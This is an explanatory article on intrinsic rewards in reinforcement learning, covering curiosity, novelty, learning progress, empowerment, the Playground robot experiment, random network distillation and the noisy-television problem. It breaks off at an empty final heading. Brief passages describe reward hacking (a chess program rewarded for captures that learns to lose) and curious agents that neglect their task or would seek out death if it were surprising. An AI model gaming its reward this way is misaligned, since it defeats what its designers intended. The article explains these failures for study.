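# Curiosity, empowerment and other rewards that AI agents compute for themselves

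## What it means for an agent to compute its own reward

In machine learning, intrinsic reward is a score that a learning program computes from its own experience, predictions or abilities, without reference to any task that somebody has set. Extrinsic reward measures progress on such a task, for example by counting points in a game or cans dropped in a bin. Since the early 1990s, researchers have built programs and robots whose reward goes up when they encounter something they failed to predict, when their predictions improve, or when their actions could greatly change what they observe next. People disagree about whether such a reward makes anything matter to the agent itself, and about whether it makes the agent less predictable and less bound by what its designers wanted.

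### Agents, rewards and returns

Intrinsic reward is a concept from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), defines the formal problem in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The agent is the part that learns and decides, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the environment's state and picks an action. One step later, it receives a number, the reward, and is in a new state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in every state. The agent learns by changing its policy as it gains experience.

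What the agent tries to maximise is the return, a sum of rewards stretching into the future:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps from now counts for about 39 per cent as much as one at the next step, and a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 10. An agent with γ at 0 considers only the next reward, while one with γ close to 1 will accept losses now for larger gains later.

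One of Sutton and Barto's examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its state is the charge of its battery, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring it one or, when the charge is low, return to its base to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery dies during a search, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. The robot learns from these rewards when to recharge, rather than following a programmed rule, and the best policy depends on how often a search on a low battery drains it completely.

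The designers control this robot through its reward, so a badly chosen reward is dangerous. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program should be rewarded only for winning, because one also rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. Researchers now call this reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the designers meant it to encourage.

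Rewarding only the final goal causes a different problem. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a character moves between rooms collecting keys and other objects, and the reward comes only after a long sequence of exactly the right moves. An agent that starts out acting mostly at random almost never reaches the reward, so it has nothing to learn from. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) uses the game to illustrate why engineers turned to intrinsic reward. They usually combine intrinsic and extrinsic reward in a weighted sum, which *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) gives as r = αr_int + βr_ext. When β is zero, the agent learns only from the reward it computes for itself.

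### What psychologists meant by "intrinsic"

The vocabulary of intrinsic motivation comes from experiments on animals whose behavior hunger and thirst could not explain. Rhesus monkeys worked for hours at mechanical puzzles without being given food, and rats crossed electrified grids to reach unfamiliar spaces. Barto (2012) recounts this history in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* as background to his own work on learning machines.

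For definitions, most engineers cite *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, by the psychologists Ryan and Deci (2000). A person is intrinsically motivated when they do something because it is "inherently interesting or enjoyable", and extrinsically motivated when they do it because it leads to some separate outcome. In the psychologists' main laboratory measure, an experimenter gives people a task, pays some of them, then announces that the task is over and leaves each person alone with it and a few distractions. The longer someone goes back to the task with nothing to gain, the stronger their intrinsic motivation is taken to be. A meta-analysis by Deci, Koestner and Ryan found that virtually every kind of expected tangible reward that depended on performance weakened intrinsic motivation, though psychologists have argued hotly over this. The engineers' weighted sum doesn't reproduce this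 effect, because adding extrinsic reward leaves the intrinsic term unchanged.

Ryan and Deci also distinguish whether a motive is intrinsic from whether it is one's own. A student who does her homework because she fears her parents is extrinsically motivated, and so is one who does it because she values the career it leads to, but the second has endorsed the goal and acts with a feeling of choice. Her motivation remains extrinsic however fully she absorbs the goal, because she still does the work for the sake of something else. In a later review, *Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation from a self-determination theory perspective* (2020), they describe autonomy as "a sense of initiative and ownership in one's actions". Ownership in this sense is part of how a person experiences acting, which a reward formula does not describe.

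Machine learning uses the same terms but applies a different test. In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, the roboticists Oudeyer and Kaplan (2008) object that their colleagues often treat "intrinsic" as a synonym of "internal". A child who studies hard because he dreams of a certain job has a motive that is internal but extrinsic. Their own criterion, taken from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, is that an activity is intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing pieces of information, whatever the information is about. A drive towards surprising situations of any kind meets this criterion, but a drive towards food does not, even though it arises inside the body, because it presupposes that a certain signal means energy. The soda-can robot's penalty for a flat battery fails the test for the same reason, even though it directly concerns the robot's own body.

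This definition no longer includes enjoyment. Barto notes that reinforcement learning theory in general makes no mention of a "feeling" of pleasantness, and he does not think a framework built on optimisation needs one. The definition is also only loosely linked to exploration. Oudeyer and Kaplan are willing to count as intrinsic a reward for seeking out whatever is most predictable, even though it would typically discourage an agent from exploring. Readers who think of the students Ryan and Deci describe will therefore read far too much into the phrase "intrinsically motivated robot".

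### Measuring surprise and control with a coin

Many intrinsic rewards rest on information theory, which began with Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. Two quantities from it matter here. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of about 0.47 bits because its outcome is easier to predict, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of zero.

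Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. It is the entropy of X minus the entropy that remains once Y is known:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Suppose a friend tosses a fair coin out of sight and calls out the result. If the friend is always right, the call removes the full 1 bit of uncertainty about the coin, so the mutual information between coin and call is 1 bit. If the friend gets one call in ten wrong at random, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the call conveys 0.53 bits. If the friend never looks at the coin, the call conveys nothing. Here mutual information measures how accurately the friend reports the coin. It can also measure how much control an agent has, with the agent's action replacing the coin and its next observation replacing the call. If an agent flicks a light switch up or down at random, the mutual information between the switch's position and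 the lamp's state is 1 bit when the switch works and zero when it is disconnected.

The main families of intrinsic reward come apart when one imagines a robot watching a fair coin, toss after toss.

- Novelty is how rarely the agent has met a state before. A reward based on counting visits dwindles quickly, because the robot has soon seen both faces many times.
- Prediction error is the gap between what the agent's model expected and what it then observed. Here the reward never dwindles, since no amount of practice lets the robot call a fair coin. The capture of a surprise-seeking agent by randomness of this sort is known as the noisy-television problem.
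- Information gain is the drop in the agent's uncertainty about the world after an event. The early tosses tell the robot something about whether the coin is fair. The thousandth tells it next to nothing.
- Learning progress is the rate at which prediction error is falling. It is nil for the coin once the robot has learnt the odds, and nil for a blank wall too, which the robot predicts perfectly from the start.
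- Empowerment is the most information, in bits, that an agent's actions could convey to its own later observations. A robot that can only watch the coin has none. Give it a hand with which to lay the coin down either way up, and it has 1 bit.

The rewards for novelty, prediction error, information gain and learning progress all change as the agent learns, so a sight that earned a high reward in the morning may earn none by the evening. By contrast, Aubret and colleagues characterise an extrinsic reward as a fixed function that does not depend on the agent's past experience. Predicting what a surprise-seeking agent will do next requires knowing both its reward formula and what it has learned so far.

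### Where the reward sits

Under the textbook convention, both extrinsic and intrinsic rewards come from outside the agent. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* counts anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. This includes a robot's motors, joints and sensors, as it would include a person's muscles and bones. It also includes the machinery that computes the reward, even if that machinery is inside the robot. Sutton and Barto's reason is that the reward defines the task, so an agent that could alter it at will would have no definite task to learn. The agent may still know how its reward is computed, because the boundary depends only on what it can control.

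Barto argues that in an animal or robot, the theory's "agent" is only the component that handles reward-based learning. An internal environment surrounds this component, still inside the skin or casing, and contains a critic that turns events into reward signals. All reward signals therefore originate inside the animal or robot, even when a pat on the head or a surprising noise triggers them. Barto adds that the source of the signal makes no difference to the learning process. He doubts that any clean line separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward, and proposes a continuum instead.

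There are good engineering reasons for the convention, but it makes the phrase "its own reward" ambiguous among at least three different claims.

In the weakest sense, an agent computes its own reward if it, or more strictly the machine containing it, does the calculation. If Barto is right, this is true of every robot with its critic on board, including the soda-can collector if it counts its own cans. Intrinsic reward is special because it is calculated from the agent's own predictions, memories and abilities.

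A stronger claim is that the agent chose its reward. This isn't true of any formula in Oudeyer and Kaplan's catalogue, since an engineer writes each one before the robot starts running. The closest are the formulas they call competence-based, in which the agent sets itself goals, such as bringing about a particular pattern in its sensors, and earns reward according to how badly it does at them or how fast it improves. The agent picks these goals, but the engineer still picked the rule that makes one goal more worth trying than another.

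The third claim is that the reward matters to the agent because it reflects the agent's "own concern", something at stake for the agent itself and not only for its designer or an observer. The agent does not seem to need to have chosen the reward for it to matter, since people don't choose to be hungry and hunger still matters to them. It is much harder to say whether computing the reward is enough. Enactivists would say it isn't, because they hold that things matter only to a self-maintaining being that could cease to exist. *Artificial Interactionism* (2022) cites a similar argument from Froese and Ziemke, that an agent can make sense of its world only if it has a kind of autonomy through which it helps make itself.

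Behaviour alone cannot show whether an agent computes its own reward. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to rate, from 0 to 100, how motivated they were to do various tasks. In separate sessions, the models chose between two tasks and carried one out. When a model chose the same task both times, that task's rating was on average 12 points higher than the other task's. Promising $1,000 for success raised the ratings and made the models more likely to choose the task. This looks much like motivation as psychologists measure it, but the experiment involved no self-generated reward, and the researchers say that the ratings should not be taken to imply any inner experience. Models trained on human writing about work and pay might well produce such patterns even with nothing at stake for them.

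### Four questions to put to each agent

The names of these rewards can be misleadingly grand, so it helps to check what a given agent's reward measures. A "curiosity" reward, for example, may be the error in predicting the next video frame. It also matters who chose the formula, whether an engineer, an automated search through many candidate formulas or, conceivably, the agent.

Agents also differ in what they lose if the signal stays low. When the soda-can robot's battery runs out, the robot scores −3, waits for rescue and then continues with a full battery. A poor return can only change the robot's policy, whereas an animal that finds no food dies. People who think nothing can matter to an agent unless it has something to lose will look at this difference first.

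Finally, unintended behaviour is harder to identify in an agent trained on intrinsic reward. A chess program that hoards pieces and loses is clearly not doing what its designers intended, because the goal of chess is to win. But the designers of an agent with intrinsic reward have often set no task, and they may have built it to find behaviour that nobody foresaw.

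## Learning progress: a robot that practises what it is getting better at

A robot rewarded for learning progress should practise whatever it is currently getting better at predicting, and move on when it stops improving. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) tried this in the Playground Experiment, with a robot dog on a baby's play mat. They set the robot no task and wanted to see whether it would move from easy activities to harder ones without anyone arranging the order, much as infants do.

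### The robot and its toys

The robot was a Sony AIBO, a four-legged robot that could not walk in this experiment. It could turn its head, swing a leg to bash something, and crouch and bite in the direction it was facing. It specified each action with up to five numbers: the pan and tilt of the head, the strength and angle of the swing, and the depth of the crouch. It was surrounded by toys that it could bite, bash or only look at. Three yes-or-no sensors detected whether a toy was in view, whether something was in the robot's mouth and whether something in front of it was swinging.

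The robot had to learn to predict these three readings from the action it chose. It would have learned very slowly by acting at random, because most random actions on the mat achieve nothing. For example, to detect a swinging toy, the robot had to hit the toy while looking at it, because the movement sensor was on its head.

Each action took about a second, and the toys came to rest before the next one began, so no action affected what the robot could do next. Oudeyer and colleagues made the environment memoryless so that the problem could be learned within a single run, which already lasted nearly a day.

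### How the algorithm turns errors into choices

The researchers named their algorithm Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. It repeats five steps.

1. The program stores every experience: the sensor readings beforehand, the action and the readings that followed.
2. It sorts these experiences into regions. At first there is only one. When a region holds 250 experiences, the program cuts it in two along a single variable, such as the depth of the crouch, at the point that leaves the outcomes within each half as similar as possible.
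3. Each region has its own predictor, which in these experiments simply finds the most similar past experience and predicts the same outcome. After the action, the program adds the squared error to a list that belongs to that region alone.
4. To measure progress, the program averages roughly the last 25 errors on the list and compares the result with the same average 15 errors earlier.
5. To choose an action, it samples some candidates, finds the region each would fall into and picks the one whose region has shown the most progress. About 35 per cent of the time it acts at random instead, which brings in experiences from regions it would otherwise neglect.

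If ē(t) is a region's average error after its t-th visit, the reward is

LP(t) = ē(t − 15) − ē(t)

The robot considers only the next reward, as if the discount rate were zero.

Suppose the robot can watch a toy sway in the draught, look at a bare patch of mat, or bite. Its average prediction error has stayed at 0.90 for the toy and 0.05 for the mat, but has fallen from 0.60 to 0.40 for biting. Progress is 0.20 for biting and 0 for the other two, so the robot bites. Once its error for biting levels off, perhaps at 0.10, biting brings no more progress and the robot switches to another activity. A robot rewarded for prediction error would instead watch the swaying toy and might never stop, which is the noisy-television problem.

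Each region needs its own error list. If the robot in this example kept a single list, its error would drop from 0.90 to 0.05 when it turned from the swaying toy to the bare mat. The program would count this as progress of 0.85, more than four times the real gain from biting, although the robot had learnt nothing. Oudeyer and colleagues point out that such a robot would come to focus on switching between activities and neglect the activities themselves.

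### What the robot did

In the run described in most detail, the robot began by acting at random, because with a single region every action looked equally promising. Then it stopped biting and bashing for a while and only moved its head. Next it bit in all directions without aiming at a toy, and then bashed in the same way. It went back to moving its head, but now looked around one of the toys, so that the toy kept leaving and re-entering its view. After that it concentrated on biting the toy it could bite, and finally on bashing the toy it could bash.

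Several runs with the physical robot gave similar patterns that differed in detail. To get statistics, the researchers recorded several thousand of the robot's actions, trained a model of the play mat on them and ran the algorithm 200 times in simulation. All 200 runs included a period in which the robot repeatedly bit the right toy, and 78 per cent included a period in which it repeatedly bashed the right toy. The complete sequence, in which looking came first and the aimless version of each action came before the accurate one, appeared in 34 per cent.

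Biting usually came before bashing. Oudeyer and colleagues relate this to the number of parameters the robot must explore for each action, which is two for looking, three for biting and four for bashing. The designers could therefore have guessed the general trend, but not the course of a particular run. In one run, the robot bashed accurately before it had concentrated on anything else.

The play mat experiment had no comparison robot with a different reward. A simpler experiment compared a curious robot with one that acted at random, both simulated robots on wheels that could make sounds. Depending on the pitch of the sound, a toy moved at random, jumped to the robot or stopped. When the toy stopped, its distance from the robot depended in a complicated way on the speeds of the wheels. The curious robot concentrated first on making the toy jump and then on making it stop, and it seldom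 used the pitches that made the toy move at random. Over 100 repetitions, it learnt the complicated part about 2.6 times faster than the random robot, but the random robot was ahead at first because the curious one started with the easy part, making the toy jump.

Oudeyer and colleagues call learning progress a drive in the same sense as an animal's drives to maintain its food level or body heat. The comparison fits the program, which acts to keep a variable high. Unlike a starving animal, though, a robot that runs out of progress merely has no reason to prefer one action to another. The engineers chose the drive, and the robot's history determined only which toy it favoured at a given moment.

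### Schmidhuber's curious controllers

The idea goes back to two 1991 papers by Schmidhuber. Both describe a program with a controller, which picks actions, and a world model, which predicts their results. In *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, Schmidhuber rewarded the controller when the world model's predictions were wrong. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, he based the reward on how quickly the predictions were expected to become more reliable, so the controller sought out situations where it had learnt to expect the world model to improve. He tested this version in an artificial environment with random elements, where it could do better than earlier systems that trained their world models by random search.

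Schmidhuber later recast the theory in terms of data compression. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) notes that a short description of past events usually captures some regularity, which also helps to predict future ones. It therefore proposes rewarding an agent whenever it finds a shorter way to store what it has already observed.

An agent that treats the first thousand digits of π as arbitrary needs about 3,300 bits to store them. If it works out what they are, it can replace them with a short program, and its reward is the number of bits saved. A thousand rolls of a ten-sided die are as surprising as a thousand digits can be by Shannon's measure, but they bring no reward because the agent can find no shorter description. A thousand zeros bring hardly any reward because their description was short from the start.

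Schmidhuber (2010) argues that this principle explains many essential aspects of science, art, music and humour, but experiments with curious programs have tested only much narrower claims. The ideal form of the theory is impossible to compute, because no general method can find the shortest program for any given data. What counts as progress therefore depends on the learner an engineer builds.

### Why progress is hard to measure

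A robot can calculate its prediction error after a single action, but it needs many such errors to estimate progress. If one region of the play mat behaved like a fair coin, each prediction there would have an even chance of being right. Under the averaging described above, chance alone would typically produce apparent progress or decline of about 0.1 in that region, half the size of the real gain from biting in the example. Averaging over more errors would reduce this noise, but the robot would be slower to notice when an activity became worth practising or stopped being so.

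Schmidhuber's early method compared the error for a situation just before and just after the program experienced it once. Oudeyer and colleagues object that random fluctuations can easily distort this comparison, and that it cannot work for a learner that memorises single experiences. After seeing one coin toss, such a learner can "predict" that toss perfectly, so pure noise would look like rapid progress.

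Separate regions solve this problem, but the comparison is fair only if each region groups similar experiences. A robot starts without categories such as "biting" or "looking", so it has to build them from the same data it uses to measure its progress.

### Whether people follow their own progress

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021), Ten, Kaushik and colleagues looked for this strategy in 382 people. Participants played an online game in which they guessed which of two foods a monster liked and found out at once whether they were right. There were four families of monsters. In the easiest, only one visible feature varied, and it determined the answer. The second had an extra feature that made no difference, the third required combining two features, and in the fourth the answers were random. After 15 compulsory rounds with each family, participants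 made 250 guesses, choosing the family each time. About half were told to learn as much as possible for a test, and the others could do as they liked.

The researchers then tried to predict each person's choices from the percentage correct over their last 15 guesses with a family and the change in that percentage between the earlier and later parts of those 15 guesses. A model with both measures fitted better than a model with either alone for more than 70 per cent of people in each group, whether or not the group expected a test.

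People who chose mainly by progress also tended to learn more. Of these people, 64 per cent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 per cent of those who mainly sought out families they got wrong, who spent more of their time on the random family. The instruction to learn also led people to guess more often on the random family. Those who expected a test spent 37 per cent of their guesses on it, compared with 23 per cent for the others.

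These results support a human progress drive less strongly than the paper's title suggests. Nobody assigned participants to follow progress, so those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways. The average fitted weight on progress was also close to zero, with a wide spread, which implies that many people tended to avoid the families where they were improving.

People may also notice progress that their scores do not yet show. Someone who has worked out three digits of a four-digit combination still cannot open the lock, but knows they are closer. *Latent Learning Progress Drives Autonomous Goal Selection in Human Reinforcement Learning* (Molinaro, Colas and colleagues, 2024) proposes that people choose goals partly by such "latent" progress, which they infer from what they know about their actions and surroundings. The Playground robot could not have done this, because its program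 detected progress only when errors fell.

### When a progress reward fails

In a text game about growing plants and animals, a reward for learning progress did worse than a plain reward for prediction error. *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) used a small language model to predict the result of each action in the game. A second copy of the model wrote hypotheses about the rules, which went into the first copy's prompt. The system kept new hypotheses if they made the observed events more probable. A separate small neural network explored the game and supplied the events.

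The researchers compared three rewards for the explorer. The first was prediction error. The second was the change in the prediction of a single event from one round to the next, counted as positive whether the prediction improved or worsened. The third smoothed this change by averaging it within six types of event that the researchers had defined by hand. In the table, 1 would mean perfect prediction throughout and 0 means no improvement over a model without hypotheses.

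| Explorer's reward | Moving to an object | Growing a plant | Growing a small animal | Growing a large animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Progress on single events | 0.98 | −0.07 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Smoothed progress by type | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| None (random actions) | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

The progress reward failed because this learner improved in rare jumps. Its predictions could change only when the system accepted new hypotheses, and the share it accepted fell from about 20 per cent to 2 per cent as good ones became harder to find. The reward was usually zero, so the explorer began to behave randomly, mainly walking from object to object. Smoothing helped, but the explorer kept returning to random behaviour if there was too little smoothing, and too much meant that it still earned reward for progress made long before.

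The game also suited prediction error as a reward, because it had no source of endless noise and its more complex events had longer descriptions, which are harder for a language model to predict. Rewarding prediction error therefore led the explorer to the events worth learning about. Levy and colleagues do not expect the events that are hardest to predict to be the ones most worth learning about in more complex environments.

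A different obstacle comes from the way a language model can learn from examples in its input without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. It is fast, so it looks like a cheap way to measure progress. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, studied a reward that compares a model's later predictions with and without a particular observation sₜ in its input:

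rₜ = Σ [log p(later observation | history) − log p(later observation | history with sₜ hidden)]

The sum runs over all observations after sₜ. If seeing sₜ makes them easier to predict, the agent earns a reward for collecting sₜ. This reward is meant to measure information gain about the environment's fixed rules.

An observation can improve later predictions without revealing anything about the rules. Seeing where a ball is now helps to predict where it will be a moment later, even for someone who already knows all the physics involved. Elmoznino and colleagues proved that longer runs do not remove the bias this causes. More generally, they proved that any reward computed from a finite number of such predictions gives the wrong information gain, on average, in at least one environment.

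The bias disappears if the result of an action depends only on the action and the fixed rules, not on the state left by earlier actions. The reward then approaches the true information gain as runs get longer. All three of the researchers' experiments met this condition. Their agents measured an unknown function at points of their choice, guessed codes in the board game Mastermind and discovered how potions transform stones in the game Alchemy. When the researchers added noise to the two games, agents rewarded for surprise did worse than agents that acted at random, while the progress reward still worked well. Without noise, rewarding surprise worked just as well in Mastermind.

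The experiments do not show how much harm the bias does when actions have lasting effects. The Playground experiment does not show this either, because the robot's toys came to rest after every action. The proof also does not cover how that robot measured progress.

### A curious robot that learns to follow commands

A simulated robot from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology drives around and pushes objects, so its actions have lasting effects. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) gave it wheels, an arm, touch sensors and a 16-by-16-pixel camera. They trained it to carry out commands such as touching the top of the yellow pillar. Six verbs, six colours and five shapes made 180 possible commands. The researchers trained the robot on 60 of them and tested it on the other 120.

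The robot's reward combined extrinsic reward for obeying the command, a bonus for varied movement and a curiosity term, which is based on information gain rather than a fall in error. The robot's model holds a probability distribution over the hidden state of the world and revises it after each observation. The curiosity reward is the size of that revision, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions before and after. The controller learns to seek observations that cause large revisions. As the model learns, similar observations cause smaller revisions, so a familiar experience gradually stops earning a curiosity reward.

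After 60,000 rounds of training, ten robots with the full curiosity reward carried out 85.1 per cent of the commands they had not trained on, compared with 41 per cent for robots without curiosity. With twice as much training, robots without curiosity reached 80.8 per cent, so curiosity mainly sped up learning.

This curiosity was partly tied to what the designers wanted. Whenever the robot achieved one of the possible goals, commanded or not, a simulated tutor's voice named it. The most successful robots earned curiosity reward for this voice as well as for what they saw and touched. Since they heard it only after achieving a goal, their curiosity probably drew them towards the kinds of action the researchers would test. Even so, Tinker and colleagues observed that midway through training the robots often seemed to play and didn't carry out their commands. By the end of training, they carried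 out commands quickly and accurately.

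## Prediction error and novelty: game-playing agents and the noisy television

Learning progress is hard to measure in a large neural network, so most researchers who trained curious agents on video games rewarded novelty or prediction error instead. With either reward, agents got through games that they could not get through by ordinary trial and error. But an agent with an endless source of reward, such as a noisy television, may have no reason to do its task.

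### Why random play fails

An agent has to make about 70 decisions to reach the first key in *Montezuma's Revenge*, according to *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026). If only 20 of them mattered, and a random agent had an even chance of getting each one right, it would reach the key about once in a million attempts. The real odds are better because more than one route works. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) reports that a random agent finds the key once every few hundred thousand steps and escapes the first room once every few million.

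The first level has 24 rooms, and later rewards are hundreds of steps apart even for a player who makes no mistakes. Agents that learn from the score alone can reach about 2,500 points, roughly half the average human score.

### Counting visits to a screen

The simplest novelty bonus shrinks as the agent repeats itself. If N(s,a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, the bonus is

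β / √N(s,a)

where β sets its size. The fourth visit earns half as much as the first. This works in a small maze, but on a game screen an enemy that has moved by one pixel makes a new state, so almost every count stays at zero.

Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate. They trained a model on the screens the agent had seen, so that it gave each screen a probability. If ρ is the probability of a screen before the model trains on it once more, and ρ′ the probability afterwards, the pseudo-count is

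N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

Suppose the agent has seen a screen once in ten frames and then sees it again. A model that simply counts frames raises the screen's probability from 1/10 to 2/11, and the formula gives a pseudo-count of exactly 1. If the probability had risen only from 0.100 to 0.101, the pseudo-count would be about 90, because such a small change means the screen was already familiar. Seeing one screen also makes similar screens more familiar to the model, so a screen can have a positive pseudo-count the first time it appears.

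The bonus was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a completely new screen and about 0.005 after 100 pseudo-visits. At the time, most published agents scored close to zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Within 50 million frames, the agent with this bonus consistently got through 15 rooms, and one run went on to reach 6,600 points.

### The curiosity module

An agent that earns reward for failing to predict pixels could watch leaves move in the wind indefinitely. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) wanted an agent to ignore such things, because it cannot control them and they do not affect it. The curiosity module in their paper, *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, has three parts.

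- An encoder, φ, turns each screen into a list of 288 numbers, its features.
- An inverse network receives the features of two consecutive screens and predicts which action the agent took between them. Training adjusts this network and the encoder together so that the prediction matches the action the agent really took.
- A forward network receives the features of the first screen and the action, and predicts the features of the second screen. It trains on the difference between its prediction, φ̂, and the features that the encoder then produces.

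The curiosity reward is the forward network's error, scaled by a constant η:

rₜ = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

A separate policy network learns to choose actions that maximize this reward. It therefore favors actions whose results the forward network predicts badly, while training the forward network reduces those errors. The encoder is not trained to represent the leaves, because their movement does not help to identify the agent's action.

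Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a nine-room map from the shooting game *Doom*, where the only reward was 1 for finding a vest. An agent without curiosity never learned to find the vest when it started at least 270 steps away. The curious agent always learned to find it from 270 steps, and in two-thirds of runs from 350. It still succeeded from 270 steps when white noise covered 40 per cent of its view, whereas an agent that predicted raw pixels struggled.

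### Predicting a random network

Burda and colleagues removed the need to predict the future at all. Their method, random network distillation, uses two neural networks. The target network, f, starts with random weights and never trains. It turns each screen x into a meaningless but fixed list of numbers. The predictor network, f̂, trains on the screens the agent visits to reproduce the target's output. The bonus is the remaining error:

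i(x) = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The two networks' outputs match closely on screens like those the predictor has trained on, but not on unfamiliar ones, so the error is a rough measure of novelty.

With this bonus added to the game score, agents averaged 8,152 points in *Montezuma's Revenge*, compared with 2,497 without it and 4,753 for an average human. The agents with the bonus were the first to beat the human average without studying human play or reading the game's internal memory. In one run, an agent visited all 24 rooms and finished the level.

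The method was weaker at long-term planning. The level has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once, and the final room is behind two doors. To reach it, an agent must leave easier doors shut and forgo the points for opening them. The bonus rarely outweighed those lost points.

### Playing without a score

Some researchers removed the score altogether. In *Doom*, Pathak and colleagues' agent learned to walk along corridors and between rooms. In *Super Mario Bros.*, it got through more than 30 per cent of the first level, and it dodged and killed enemies without being directly rewarded for either. It got stuck at a pit because jumping across needed a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. An agent that had learned the first level got worse when it continued training on the third level for curiosity alone. It could not get past a certain point and had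 already learned to predict everything before it, so it received almost no reward.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues ran this kind of test in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents received neither the score nor a signal that a game had ended. The version with Pathak's features still scored higher than random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent trained on many more copies of the game in parallel discovered 11 levels. When curious agents controlled both sides of *Pong*, their rallies eventually grew so long that the software running the game malfunctioned.

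These agents also tended to keep themselves alive, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. They received no penalty for dying. Burda and colleagues write that to such an agent, death is "just another transition", to be avoided only if it is boring. An agent with the same reward would have sought out death if what came next had been surprising enough.

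The high scores are due in large part to designers placing new sights and challenges along the path to victory, so an agent looking for novelty tends to pick up points on the way. In games where novelty had little to do with score, curious agents sometimes scored below random play, as in *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*.

### The television in the maze

Burda and colleagues also built a test of the noisy-television problem. An agent started at one end of a nine-room maze and earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal at the other. It usually learned to reach the goal every time if it had curiosity, but never found it otherwise. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched the television to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically. In some long runs the agent still learned to reach the goal consistently, so accounts that say the television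 captured the agent, as they often do, slightly overstate the result.

A coin flip shows why randomness attracts an agent whose reward is its squared prediction error. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 on every flip, however many flips the agent sees. If the agent can also visit a room that it can learn to predict, the squared error there might start at 0.5 and fall by 0.05 with each visit. The sixth visit then brings a reward of 0.25, the same as the coin, and the seventh brings 0.20. From the seventh visit on, the coin gives the larger reward, even though the agent still has something to learn in the room.

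The 54-environment study found no such trap in the ordinary games, but Burda and colleagues found one in *Montezuma's Revenge* in their work on random networks. Following a common testing practice, they had the game sometimes repeat the agent's last action at random. An agent with a prediction-error bonus averaged 400 points and ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because it could never predict whether its next step would take it across the boundary.

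### Repairs and where they fail

Pathak's encoder filters out noise that has nothing to do with the agent, but not noise that the agent can trigger with a remote control. If the picture changes when the agent presses the button, the change helps to identify the action, so training encourages the encoder to represent it. The television in the maze slowed down the agent with this encoder too.

Random network distillation can handle the coin because the target network always gives the same output for the same image. Once the predictor has learned the outputs for heads and tails, further flips earn the agent almost no reward. White noise is harder because the screen never shows the same picture twice. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) note that the method can still rate random observations as highly novel however long the agent watches them.

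An agent rewarded for learning progress, like the Playground robot, would get no reward from the coin, but in 2017 Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress from images.

Another approach is to estimate how much of the error is noise that no learning could remove, and to reward only the rest. An agent watching the coin would learn to expect an error of 0.25 and, on average, receive no reward for it. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) tested such an agent in a grid of rooms where one action filled about half of its next view with random values. An ordinary prediction-error agent visited far fewer places when this television was present, while the agent with the noise estimate was almost unaffected. But the agent has to learn the noise estimate too, so a room that is difficult but learnable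 could look like noise at first, and the agent might leave before learning anything there.

Combining two intrinsic rewards can also help. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) placed simulated agents in a grid with deadly lava and slippery ice, which made their movements unpredictable. The agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most, but kept returning to the ice and sliding into the lava. In theory, information gain should fade on ice, as it does with repeated coin flips, but the agent's estimate of it stayed high. An agent rewarded for empowerment, its control over what happens next, avoided death by staying where it started. An agent rewarded for the sum of the two explored most of the grid and made more discoveries per death than agents with either reward alone. The advantage was smaller for agents that had to learn their own representation of the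 grid from images.

### When the bonus displaces the task

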